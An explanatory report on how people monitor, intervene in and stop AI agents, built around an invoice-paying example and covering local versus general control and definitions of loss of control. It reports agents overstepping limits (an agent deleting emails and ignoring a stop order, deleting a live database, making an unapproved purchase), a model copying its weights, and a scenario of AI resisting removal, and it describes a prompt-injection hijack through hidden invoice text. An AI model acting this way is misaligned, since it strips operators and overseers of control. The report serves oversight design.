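# Human Oversight and Control of AI Agents

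## What it takes to control an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. An agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them, for example when it sends an email or moves money, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it. Companies began deploying agents in earnest after late 2023, using large language models to run them, and lawmakers, developers and researchers have since tried to work out how people can stay in charge of them. This effort is usually called "human oversight and control", although oversight and control mean different things.

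### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or pay a bill by itself. When it writes a request to use a tool, a second piece of software, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model reads its goal and what has happened so far, plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until the task is finished or something stops it. Most agents share this loop, from coding agents such as Claude Code to personal assistants such as OpenClaw, according to *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026).

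Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for £48,000 of oak panels arrives by email. The agent opens the attachment and picks out the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. It finds the matching order in the purchasing system, confirms from the warehouse record that the panels arrived, and sends a payment instruction to the bank. If the amounts differ, it writes to the supplier instead. Then it moves on to the next invoice. The firm's finance manager assigned the agent this work and is responsible for what it does, so the manager is its operator. The overseer, the person who watches or approves the payments, may be the manager or a clerk. Whether the operator must have control, or any human may, is a separate dispute.

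Many tasks are much longer than this one. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) contains 138 tasks in 32 scenarios drawn from everyday uses of AI, and a scenario takes an average of 90 tool calls and hours of running time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of task they can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. It published its newest measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now manage tasks of about one human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

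The figure describes how hard the work is, not how long an agent can act alone, as METR points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and for an overseer this speed may matter more than the difficulty. If a colleague takes a week over a job, somebody has a week to notice that it is going wrong, but with an agent they might have only a day.

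People vary widely in how much they leave to agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions. The median turn of the company's coding agent lasted about 45 seconds, according to the newsletter Latent Space, but experienced users let it run without step-by-step approval more than half the time, compared with 20% for newcomers. EconoTimes reported later figures from OpenAI on its own researchers in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Working without human help in October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not reliably measure the agents' ability.

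An agent that can work alone may still work poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Firms are therefore giving long stretches of unattended work to systems that still need checking.

### Monitoring, altering, stopping

In practice, controlling an agent has three parts: monitoring it, changing how it behaves, and stopping it altogether. The last two are interventions, which must take effect in time.

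Monitoring means observing what the agent does, while it works or afterwards from its records. The finance manager might have a live list of payments, the agent's log and the bank's statement. The statement shows that £48,000 left the account, but only the log shows that the invoice carried a new account number and that the agent paid without querying it.

An agent's behaviour can be altered in several ways, some faster than others. The manager can block a single payment, or redirect the agent by telling it to confirm the new account with the supplier first. Restrictions last longer. The manager might cut the limit per payment from £50,000 to £5,000, or stop the agent from paying accounts that are not on an approved list. Retraining the underlying model is the most fundamental change and takes the longest, and a furniture maker would normally need the model's developer to do it.

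Stopping the invoice agent could mean shutting down its process or withdrawing its access to the bank, and the choice matters. Some long-running agents use durable execution, which Prakash describes as a technique where the software records the result of each step and, after a crash, runs the program again from that record. If a manager only kills the process, it may start again unless somebody also cancels the task. Stopping the agent also does not reverse an instruction that the bank has already carried out.

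Without any one of these parts, the other two lose most of their value. A manager with a perfect log might see on a Saturday morning that the agent is processing a batch of forged invoices, but if only the software vendor can change or halt the agent, and the vendor is closed until Monday, the manager can't prevent further losses over the weekend. A manager with a stop button but no monitoring presses it when the real supplier calls to ask for its money, three weeks after the money went elsewhere. A manager who can watch and stop the agent but not adjust it has to halt every payment to question one, and will be tempted to let a doubtful payment through.

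Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait appears to have been lost when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails, and continued when Yue told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote afterwards; she had to run to the computer on which it was working. She could see what the agent was doing, but had no effective way to control it until she reached that computer.

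Cases like these turn on time. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, list among the main ways control fails a mismatch of speeds: the harm arrives sooner than a person can understand the situation and react. One can write the condition for control as an inequality:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the harm is past undoing*

Suppose an alert reaches the finance manager one minute after the agent requests a payment, the manager needs four minutes to compare the invoice with the supplier's file, and a block takes ten seconds to reach the bank. Stopping a payment therefore takes five minutes and ten seconds. If the bank moves money at once and cannot get it back, the manager has no control over that payment, however good the log and the button are. If the firm holds every payment until five in the afternoon, the delay gives the manager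 control over nearly all of them, even though the agent is the same.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who design such arrangements describe them by where the human stands when the agent acts.

With a human *in the loop*, the agent waits for a person's decision before it acts. It reads the £48,000 invoice, matches it to the order, prepares the payment and stops. The manager checks the new account number and approves or refuses the payment. No money moves while the agent waits, even if the wait is long. In Prakash's example, a purchasing agent waits two days for a manager to approve a price.

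With a human *on the loop*, the agent pays by itself while the manager watches and can step in. The payment appears on a screen, perhaps with a flag beside the changed account, and goes through unless the manager holds it. If the manager is absent, every payment goes through, whereas none would under the first arrangement.

With a human *out of the loop*, the agent pays at three in the morning and nobody can intervene. The firm may still have set a spending limit beforehand, and it will find the payment in its books later.

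These labels fit individual actions better than whole agents. The same firm could let its agent pay invoices under £500 on its own, have a clerk watch payments up to £10,000, and require approval for anything larger. Having a person in the loop also doesn't prove that anyone is in control. Manheim and Homewood warn of systems in which the human's job is to approve decisions the machine has in effect already made, which adds only "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process.

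These ideas are older than language models. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent decades on what he called supervisory control, in which a person programs a computer from time to time and keeps receiving information from it, while the computer runs the cycle of sensing and acting. Often, either the machine keeps working while a person checks and adjusts it, which is close to a human on the loop, or it carries out one instruction, reports back and waits for the next. Engineers liked this approach for remote robots because the machine makes quick corrections locally, so a slow connection to the human does little damage. But it also keeps the human out of quick decisions, which is harmless when a robot arm is steadying its grip but riskier when an agent is making a bank transfer. The terms human in, on and out of the loop became familiar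 through the debate over autonomous weapons. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty used them to distinguish weapons that a person must set in action, weapons that a person can call off, and weapons that act without human involvement.

### Oversight without control, and control without oversight

Laws and standards, the European Union's AI Act among them, call for human oversight, and Manheim and Homewood complain that such texts leave the term vague and often blur it with control. They start from research on company boards, where control is the capacity to initiate, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching over what other people do. Carried over to AI, control is an operational matter: it works before or during an action, and its aim is to prevent a failure. Oversight either looks back at what has happened or works at the level of management and policy. It finds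 failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. For the invoice agent, the division looks roughly like this:

| | Control | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Before a payment | Software enforces a spending cap and a list of approved accounts | Testers send the agent forged invoices to see which ones it pays |
| During a payment | The manager approves it, holds it or freezes the agent | An anomaly detector alerts the manager to an unusual payment |
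| After a payment | None over this payment; new limits affect only the next | Auditors review the records, and the firm tries to recover the money |

People can control a system in advance only if someone can define what it may do. Engineers routinely do this for devices such as fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for any human to supervise. A £50,000 spending cap is just as easy to define, but a rule such as "pay only for goods we really needed" is not. Where the limits are incomplete, people must continue to exercise some judgement.

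The oversight entries in the first two rows prevent nothing by themselves. A test with forged invoices makes the firm safer only if somebody then tightens a limit, and an alert helps only if the manager can still hold the payment. Manheim and Homewood state as a general rule that oversight aimed at prevention needs control to work.

Once an agent has caused damage, much depends on whether the firm can undo it. Banks catch some fraud late and still reverse the transfer, and where repair is cheap and quick, a firm may reasonably rely on review afterwards. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of how well supervision works, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose an agent makes ten bad payments in a quarter. Auditors examine half of all payments, recognise 80% of the bad ones they see, and recover the money in half of those cases. The firm therefore recovers 0.5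 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the bad payments, or two of the ten, even though no stage of the audit was very poor.

An organisation can easily have control without oversight, or the reverse. If the bank enforces the £50,000 cap and nobody ever looks at the payments beneath it, the firm has control without oversight, and its agent could pay a £900 invoice twice every month for years. A firm with thorough quarterly audits but no means of holding a payment has oversight without control, because it finds bad payments only after they are made. Manheim and Homewood accept that such review can fulfil a management duty and teach lessons to other firms, but they think it is not enough to protect against loss of control, when humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a system.

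The boundary is less firm than the table suggests, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge with the example of a factory line that ends in a human quality check. If a clerk inspects the agent's payments before they go to the bank, the firm may describe agent and clerk as a single system with a human in the loop, or the clerk as overseeing a separate machine. The clerk's work is the same either way. Manheim and Homewood therefore put more weight on documentation than on the label. Stating only that there is a human in the loop would not be enough. For each method, they want an organisation to record which risk it addresses, when it operates, what the human does, what has to be true for it to work and how it might fail.

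People who accept these terms still disagree about how to keep control. Some want a human to approve every consequential action. Others would let agents act and have people step in when needed. A third group relies on limits set beforehand and on the organisation around the agent. A fourth thinks nobody will be able to keep highly capable agents under control. They disagree on three questions of fact: whether people catch an agent's mistakes, whether anyone can see what it is doing, and whether anyone can correct or stop it.

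## Control by the responsible operator and control by any human

People who want AI agents to stay under human control do not always mean control by the same people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that it is always relative to who holds it. One group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. With AI agents, it matters most whether the people in control are also responsible for what the agent does.

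*Local control* is control by the people responsible for an agent, meaning its operator and anyone acting for the operator. *General control* is control by at least one human, whoever that is. The furniture maker has local control of its invoice agent as long as the finance manager can monitor it and intervene in time. If the manager loses that ability but someone at the bank or the cloud provider still has it, general control remains.

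An agent controlled by its operator (local control) is also controlled by at least one human (general control), because operators are people or organisations of people. General control doesn't guarantee local control, since an agent can escape its operator while somebody else still controls it.

### Some human or every human

The phrase "any human can control the agent" has two readings. To distinguish them, let C(h) mean that human *h* can control the agent.

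- Some human can control it: ∃h C(h)
- Every human can control it: ∀h C(h)

General control is the claim that some human can control the agent, and safety requires no more than that. If every human could control the invoice agent, a forger could approve the forged invoice, and a rival firm could tell the agent to stop paying for oak. Control by every human is also impossible when people disagree. If the manager orders the agent to hold the £48,000 and the forger orders it to pay, only one order can take effect.

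The weaker claim also has a gap. General control guarantees that some human can control the agent, but that human may be the wrong one, such as someone who stole it.

### Four situations with the invoice agent

| Situation | Who can steer the agent | Who can stop it | Local control | General control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | The manager | The manager, the bank, the cloud provider | Yes | Yes |
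| An outsider has hijacked it | The outsider | The manager, once aware; the bank; the cloud provider | No | Yes |
| The manager cannot log in | Nobody | The cloud provider | No | Yes, but only to stop it |
| It runs on machines nobody can find | Nobody | Nobody | No | No |

An attacker can hijack an AI agent through the documents it works on, because the model receives both its orders and those documents as text and can mistake one for the other. For example, a forger might add a line to an invoice, in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay the new account without querying the change. The manager can't see the line, but the agent reads it and may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), an agenda with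 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes defences against it among the research priorities for AI agents.

The manager's stop button works throughout the hijacking, but the manager has still lost control because nothing on the screen gives a reason to press it. Local control returns when somebody notices the new account number, which may be after the money is gone.

The planted text determines how much control the outsider gains. If a single line redirects one payment, the outsider cannot watch what happens next or call the payment back. If the line tells the agent to check a certain web page for further orders and post its results there, the outsider can monitor and redirect the agent much as the manager used to. In both cases the bank can refuse the payments and the cloud provider can suspend the servers, so humans can still control the agent.

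In the third situation, an intruder has changed the passwords and disappeared, and the agent keeps following its last orders. The manager knows something is wrong but can't stop the agent. The cloud provider could, but it doesn't read the firm's invoices and so doesn't know that it should. General control exists only if the two get in touch. Suppose an alert arrives after one minute, the manager takes 20 minutes to reach the right person at the provider and 15 to prove they are entitled to ask for a suspension, and the suspension takes one minute. The agent then stops after 37 minutes, compared with about five when the manager could hold a payment directly. The suspension will probably also halt everything else the firm runs on those servers.

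Arrangements like this are common because no single party fully controls a typical agent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's document describes responsibility for managing agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can ensure an agent is safe alone.

The last situation is hypothetical for an invoice agent. The software would have to keep copies of itself running on computers that no one had identified, or find some other way to survive every attempt to cut it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model had copied what it was told were its own weights to a new server. Whether humans can keep general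 control of much more capable agents is a separate dispute.

### What official definitions count as loss of control

Published definitions of loss of control rarely specify whether they mean loss of control by the responsible operator or by all humans. Readers usually have to infer this from whether the definition uses the word "operator", "developers", "humans" or "anyone".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the clearest source on this distinction. In its loss of control scenarios, AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This is a loss of general control. A hijacked agent does not qualify, however much it steals, because the hijacker controls it.

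The reference to cost is new. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, observed that this left unclear whether a situation counts if people could end it, but only with enormous difficulty. Under the 2026 wording, it does. If the only way to stop an agent is to cut off a region's electricity, general control has failed for the report's purposes, even though someone could still cut the power.

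People can also cause a loss of general control on purpose. The Singapore Consensus warns that people could deliberately release highly agentic systems, and the International AI Safety Report mentions malice and a belief that humans should have less control over AI as possible motives. Such a person controls the agent at first but may end up with no more control over it than anyone else.

The European Union's definition is harder to place because it refers to "humans", which could mean the developer, the user or everybody. It comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide that, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's concern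 with humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". These abilities resemble the parts of intervention, and the "or" means that losing any one of them is enough to meet the definition.

Read literally, the Code would cover incidents that already happen. Stix and colleagues give two examples: a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after people had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases, the person responsible briefly failed to direct the agent reliably. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such events, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. This is a convincing reason to exclude small incidents, but it does not settle whose control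 counts. A developer could lose control of a widely used model, with serious effects on the market, while cloud providers could still shut it down.

Other definitions are local because they specify who loses control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a state in which "the human operator is no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

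The operator and the developer can want different things. Uuk and colleagues note that a model that faithfully follows its developer's intentions may give its users less control, because it refuses some of their instructions. If a developer has trained the model never to pay an account less than a week old, the finance manager can't make the agent pay a genuine supplier with a newer account, even though the agent is working as the developer intended.

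### The American and Chinese glossaries

Two glossaries show how easily people confuse the kinds of control. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Each side wrote a glossary so that the other would know what it meant by its terms.

In the American glossary, Brookings (2024) defines loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". This most naturally means that no human can, which makes it a loss of general control. Under the Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), control is lost if either the system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. An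 agent that pays the wrong invoice while a manager watches, able to stop it, meets the first condition. Most engineers would call that a mistake and would reserve "loss of control" for cases where the manager can't stop the agent.

Tsinghua CISS also lists an entry from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on extremists and terrorists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The AI may be doing exactly what a human wants, so general control is intact, but the authorities have lost something close to local control. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree to prevent "loss of control" while the American means AI that nobody commands and the Chinese official also means AI controlled by the wrong people.

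Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests adapting two tests in international law for when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group, replacing "armed group" with "AI system". A state has *overall control* of a group if, besides funding, training or equipping it, the state organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. *Effective control* is narrower and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts.

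The furniture maker has overall control of the agent because it set the agent's task, gave it access to the bank and decided its limits. It has effective control of the £48,000 payment only if the manager ordered or approved that payment. The firm would usually be accountable under both tests if a human was in the loop, but clearly accountable only under the overall control test if a human was on the loop. In the latter case, if a forger had redirected the payment, the firm could argue that it had no effective control of it.

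Both tests concern the link between one controller and what it controls, so the analogy helps with local control but cannot show whether anybody else could have stopped the agent. A further difficulty is that a court applies these tests afterwards, to assign responsibility, whereas a manager needs control before the money moves.

The Brookings glossary also includes a distinction from military doctrine between *command*, the authority to tell someone what to do, and *control*, the act of telling them. After the hijacking, the manager still has command of the invoice agent, but the forger controls it without having that authority. Local control exists when the same party has both command and control.

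### Grades of loss

Since definitions vary so much, Stix and colleagues propose grading losses of control by their severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event affects, and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the damage already under way.

This produces three grades:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm, and people can contain it easily. The deleted database and the unapproved purchase belong here.
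- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

To find where the boundaries lie, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The researchers set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, which is a threshold that US agencies used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. All 12 scenarios were above it. Eight were bounded and four ended in extinction, with estimated costs from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

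They placed the scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

*score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)*

The misdirected oak payment of roughly $60,000 would score 32, compared with 62 for the national threshold and 71 for the least costly of the 12 scenarios. A loss that could bankrupt a small firm is therefore far below anything the researchers would call loss of control. They accept this because they think a deviation may be an early warning of loss of control but is not itself loss of control.

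One of the bounded scenarios, taken from work by Kalra and Boudreaux, shows how the grades relate to the two kinds of control. An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing operations at hospitals and ports. The AI resists removal, but people eventually take the systems offline, and recovery is slow. The administrators lose local control early, but enough general control survives, or returns, to end the crisis.

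The researchers partly acknowledge a weakness in the grading. They could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, which makes the two equal at every point on their graph. The grades therefore measure damage but do not show who lost control, and they cannot represent an event that does little harm but that nobody can stop. For example, an agent that runs on a machine no one can locate and pays a £900 invoice twice every month would be a total loss of general control, yet it would cost less than a single forged bill for panels.

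### Responsibility and the last defence

One reason to put local control first is that the operator is responsible for the agent. The furniture maker chose to use an agent, gave it access to the bank and bears the loss when it pays a forger. The firm also knows things that outsiders do not, such as whether the oak panels arrived. If other people could steer the agent, the firm would answer for decisions it had not made, and after a failure everyone involved could blame someone else. The International AI Safety Report already lists liability for harm by AI agents as a problem for policymakers, particularly where several agents interact.

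This argument assumes that the operator is competent and honest. A fraudster who uses an agent to send forged invoices has excellent local control, and improving that control would only make the fraud more efficient. A well-meaning operator can also fail, for example by leaving for the weekend without noticing a problem. In both cases, the victims need someone other than the operator who can intervene.

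General control is that last defence. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, examines its most extreme form, in which one or more governments have to stop an AI system that has escaped everyone else's control. The plan targets the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that such a system needs to run. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system actively resists, officials would escalate from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and denying access to computing power, and then to switching off critical infrastructure. The more drastic steps would need national-security authorisation.

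They would also do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, and that a contained system might have left dormant copies ready to start again when the power returns. A last defence of this kind is a poor substitute for an operator who can hold a single payment, because it lets humans stop a system but not direct it to do anything useful, and because the harm may make officials hesitate until it is too late.

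Local control matters more for everyday failures because the responsible operator can act faster, with fewer resources and better information. General control becomes more important as the possible harm grows, because a society cannot let its protection against a catastrophe depend on one operator's competence.

### Who else should be able to stop an agent

The two priorities conflict when giving outsiders power over an agent weakens its operator's control. The conflict is much smaller for stopping than for steering. A person who can steer the invoice agent can send the firm's money anywhere, while a person who can only stop it can make the payments late. In most settings, the worst harm from a wrongful stop is much smaller than the worst harm from a wrongful order, so it is safer to let more people stop an agent than to let more people direct it.

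Stopping an agent can still cause harm. A competitor could halt the furniture maker's payments on the day its wages are due, or a criminal could demand money for not stopping the agent. Stopping an agent that balances an electricity grid or adjusts a patient's medication might itself injure people.

A simple calculation suggests how many people should be able to stop an agent. Suppose each person with a stop button has a 50% chance of using it when it is needed, independently of the others, and a 1% chance per year of using it wrongly. With *n* people, the chance that at least one acts when needed is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and the expected number of wrongful stops per year is 0.01*n*.

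| People who can stop the agent | Chance that someone does when needed | Expected wrongful stops per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a pattern in which protection levels off after a few people while abuse keeps growing with each additional person who gets a button. The assumption of independence also overstates the protection that large groups provide, because ten people who all rely on the same misleading log may do little better than one. Adding a bank that sees the payments and a cloud provider that sees the servers is more useful than adding nine more clerks in the same office.

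This favours a short list of people who can stop the agent, who have different sources of information and must prove their identity and leave a record when they intervene. A stop that pauses the agent and lets the operator restart it after a check is also less attractive to a blackmailer than one that destroys the agent's work. But if the operator is the fraudster, they must not be able to restart the agent alone.

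### Models that anyone can download

Openly downloadable models strain local and general control in a different way. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, change it, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. It gives up these powers over every downloaded copy if it publishes the weights, as the makers of *open-weight* models do. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's document describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

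Users lose no control when a developer releases a model's weights. If the furniture maker runs its invoice agent on an open-weight model in its own office, the manager can shut the agent down on a Saturday without waiting for a vendor to open on Monday. The firm can also retrain the model, or keep using a version it has tested after the developer has moved on. It may well have more local control than a customer of a closed model. But a fraudster who downloads the same model gains just as much control, and the developer can no longer cut the fraudster off.

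General control of each copy can therefore remain intact while nobody controls all of them. The notation from earlier helps here, with *c* standing for a copy of the model:

- For every copy, some human can stop it: ∀c ∃h
- Some human can stop every copy: ∃h ∀c

Both kinds of control are possible when a closed model runs on the developer's servers, but an open-weight model allows at best the first, control by the responsible operator. Suppose researchers discover that a certain phrase in an invoice makes a popular model pay any account it is given. If the model is closed, the developer can correct the fault for all its customers in one update. If it is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected version, but each operator has to install it, and those who do not hear about it, or who profit from the fault, will keep running the old one.

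## The case for human approval of consequential actions

Proponents of human approval want a person to approve every consequential action before an agent carries it out, which is the most direct way for an operator to keep control of the agent. An action is consequential when it is hard to undo and matters to somebody, such as sending £48,000, rejecting a job applicant or firing a weapon. Opening an attachment does not qualify, and hardly anyone proposes that a manager approve it.

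In the strongest form of this view, the approver must understand the decision, be able to refuse it, and answer for it afterwards. A clerk who clicks "approve" because the payment run can't finish without approval meets none of these conditions. The moral, legal and safety arguments for such an approver are separate, and they do not all justify the same amount of human involvement.

### The moral argument

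Someone harmed by an agent's action can reasonably ask who decided on it and why. Sometimes there is no good answer. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of the furniture maker, the finance manager did not know about the payment, and software cannot bear blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. A human approver fills this gap if they knew what they were approving and could have refused.

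Some people go further and think it wrong to leave certain decisions to a machine, however well it makes them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists this among the main objections to autonomous weapons and names the Holy See as one source of it. The objection is strong when the decision is whether to kill someone and very weak when it is whether to pay for oak panels. Decisions about firing someone or granting asylum fall somewhere between. A person who loses a job may feel wronged if no human ever considered the case, even if a human would have decided the same way.

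Opponents can reply that people can accept responsibility in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A manager who lets an agent pay invoices on its own may likewise have to answer for its payments. This reply works for mistakes the manager could have foreseen, but less well when the agent fails in a way nobody at the firm had imagined.

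### The legal argument

Courts can make a firm pay for damage just because the firm caused it, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If an agent makes a payment that nobody at the firm knows about, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. If an informed person had to approve the payment, courts could hold that person responsible without extending the law.

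Some laws also protect the people whom a decision affects. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits companies from making decisions about people solely by automated means if the effects are legal or similarly serious, as with a credit application. Exceptions include explicit consent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) explains that human oversight takes a decision outside this prohibition only if the oversight is meaningful. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision where lenders relied on it heavily, even though the lenders made the final decisions.

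The legal argument is strongest for criminal cases and for decisions that people have a right to challenge. It is a weaker reason to require approval of ordinary payments. If an agent sends a supplier's money to a forger, a court can order the firm to pay the supplier without finding an individual who understood what the agent was doing.

### The safety argument

The manager in the earlier example needed five minutes and ten seconds to stop a payment, which was too long if the bank moved the money at once. If payments require approval, that time delays the firm's business, but no money leaves the account while the manager decides.

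A human may also notice what the agent missed. Hidden text that hijacks the invoice agent has no effect on a manager, who may wonder why the supplier has changed banks. This benefit disappears if the manager reads only the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent can write a reassuring one.

A rough calculation shows which actions deserve a check. Let *p* be the probability that an action is bad, *d* the probability that the approver catches it, *L* the loss that nobody could recover and *c* the cost of checking. Approval is worthwhile when

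*p × d × L > c*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, the manager catches 70% of those, and a four-minute check costs £2.67 of the manager's time. Checking a £48,000 payment prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.7 × £48,000 = £33.60, far more than the check costs. Checking a £300 payment prevents an expected loss of only 21p. The check breaks even at about £3,800. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the manager stays equally alert however many payments arrive, which is an empirical question. But the example shows why the safety argument supports requiring approval for *consequential* actions and gives little support to requiring it for everything.

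### Meaningful human control

The best-developed theory behind this view grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. The British organisation Article 36 argued that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and many governments adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to use.

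Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may recognise that someone outside needs help, but the phobia stops them from acting on that reason. Someone under hypnosis responds to reasons, but the reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which humans act, and they derive one condition from each of the theory's two requirements.

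**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We can test this by considering what the system would do in different circumstances. The furniture maker's reason for paying a supplier is that the supplier delivered the panels it ordered. The agent tracks this reason if it would pay when the panels had arrived, but not if they hadn't or if the account belonged to a stranger.

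Good results alone do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. An invoice agent might pay whenever the order number on an invoice matches one in the purchasing system. It would handle every genuine invoice correctly but would also pay a forged invoice with a copied order number. To test for tracking, the firm has to change one fact at a time and see whether the agent's decision changes as it should.

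**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also knows that others may hold them responsible. The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that hidden text can fool the agent but assume that customers check every payment. The finance manager knows that the payments are their responsibility but believes the vendor has made the agent impossible to fool. Neither the engineers nor the manager meet both requirements, so the system fails the tracing condition.

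Human presence alone does not satisfy either condition. A person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but has too little information to control anything. The theory also does not require a person to approve each action. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro wants a human decision before every attack by an autonomous weapon, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a commander could in principle exercise control earlier, by choosing where and how to use the weapon. They doubt, however, that existing military procedures give commanders enough understanding to do so.

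This theory therefore supports only part of the case for approval. Its conditions allow the finance manager to set the agent up carefully and then leave it alone, as long as the agent tracks the firm's reasons. The need for approval depends on how many of those reasons the firm can specify beforehand. The firm can easily write a rule about account numbers, but it will find it harder to settle in advance whether to pay early when a small supplier is about to go bankrupt. A person who looks at the case may see a reason that nobody thought to include.

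### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are not yet a specification. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, derived four properties that designers could build into a system. Each has a fairly concrete meaning for the invoice agent.

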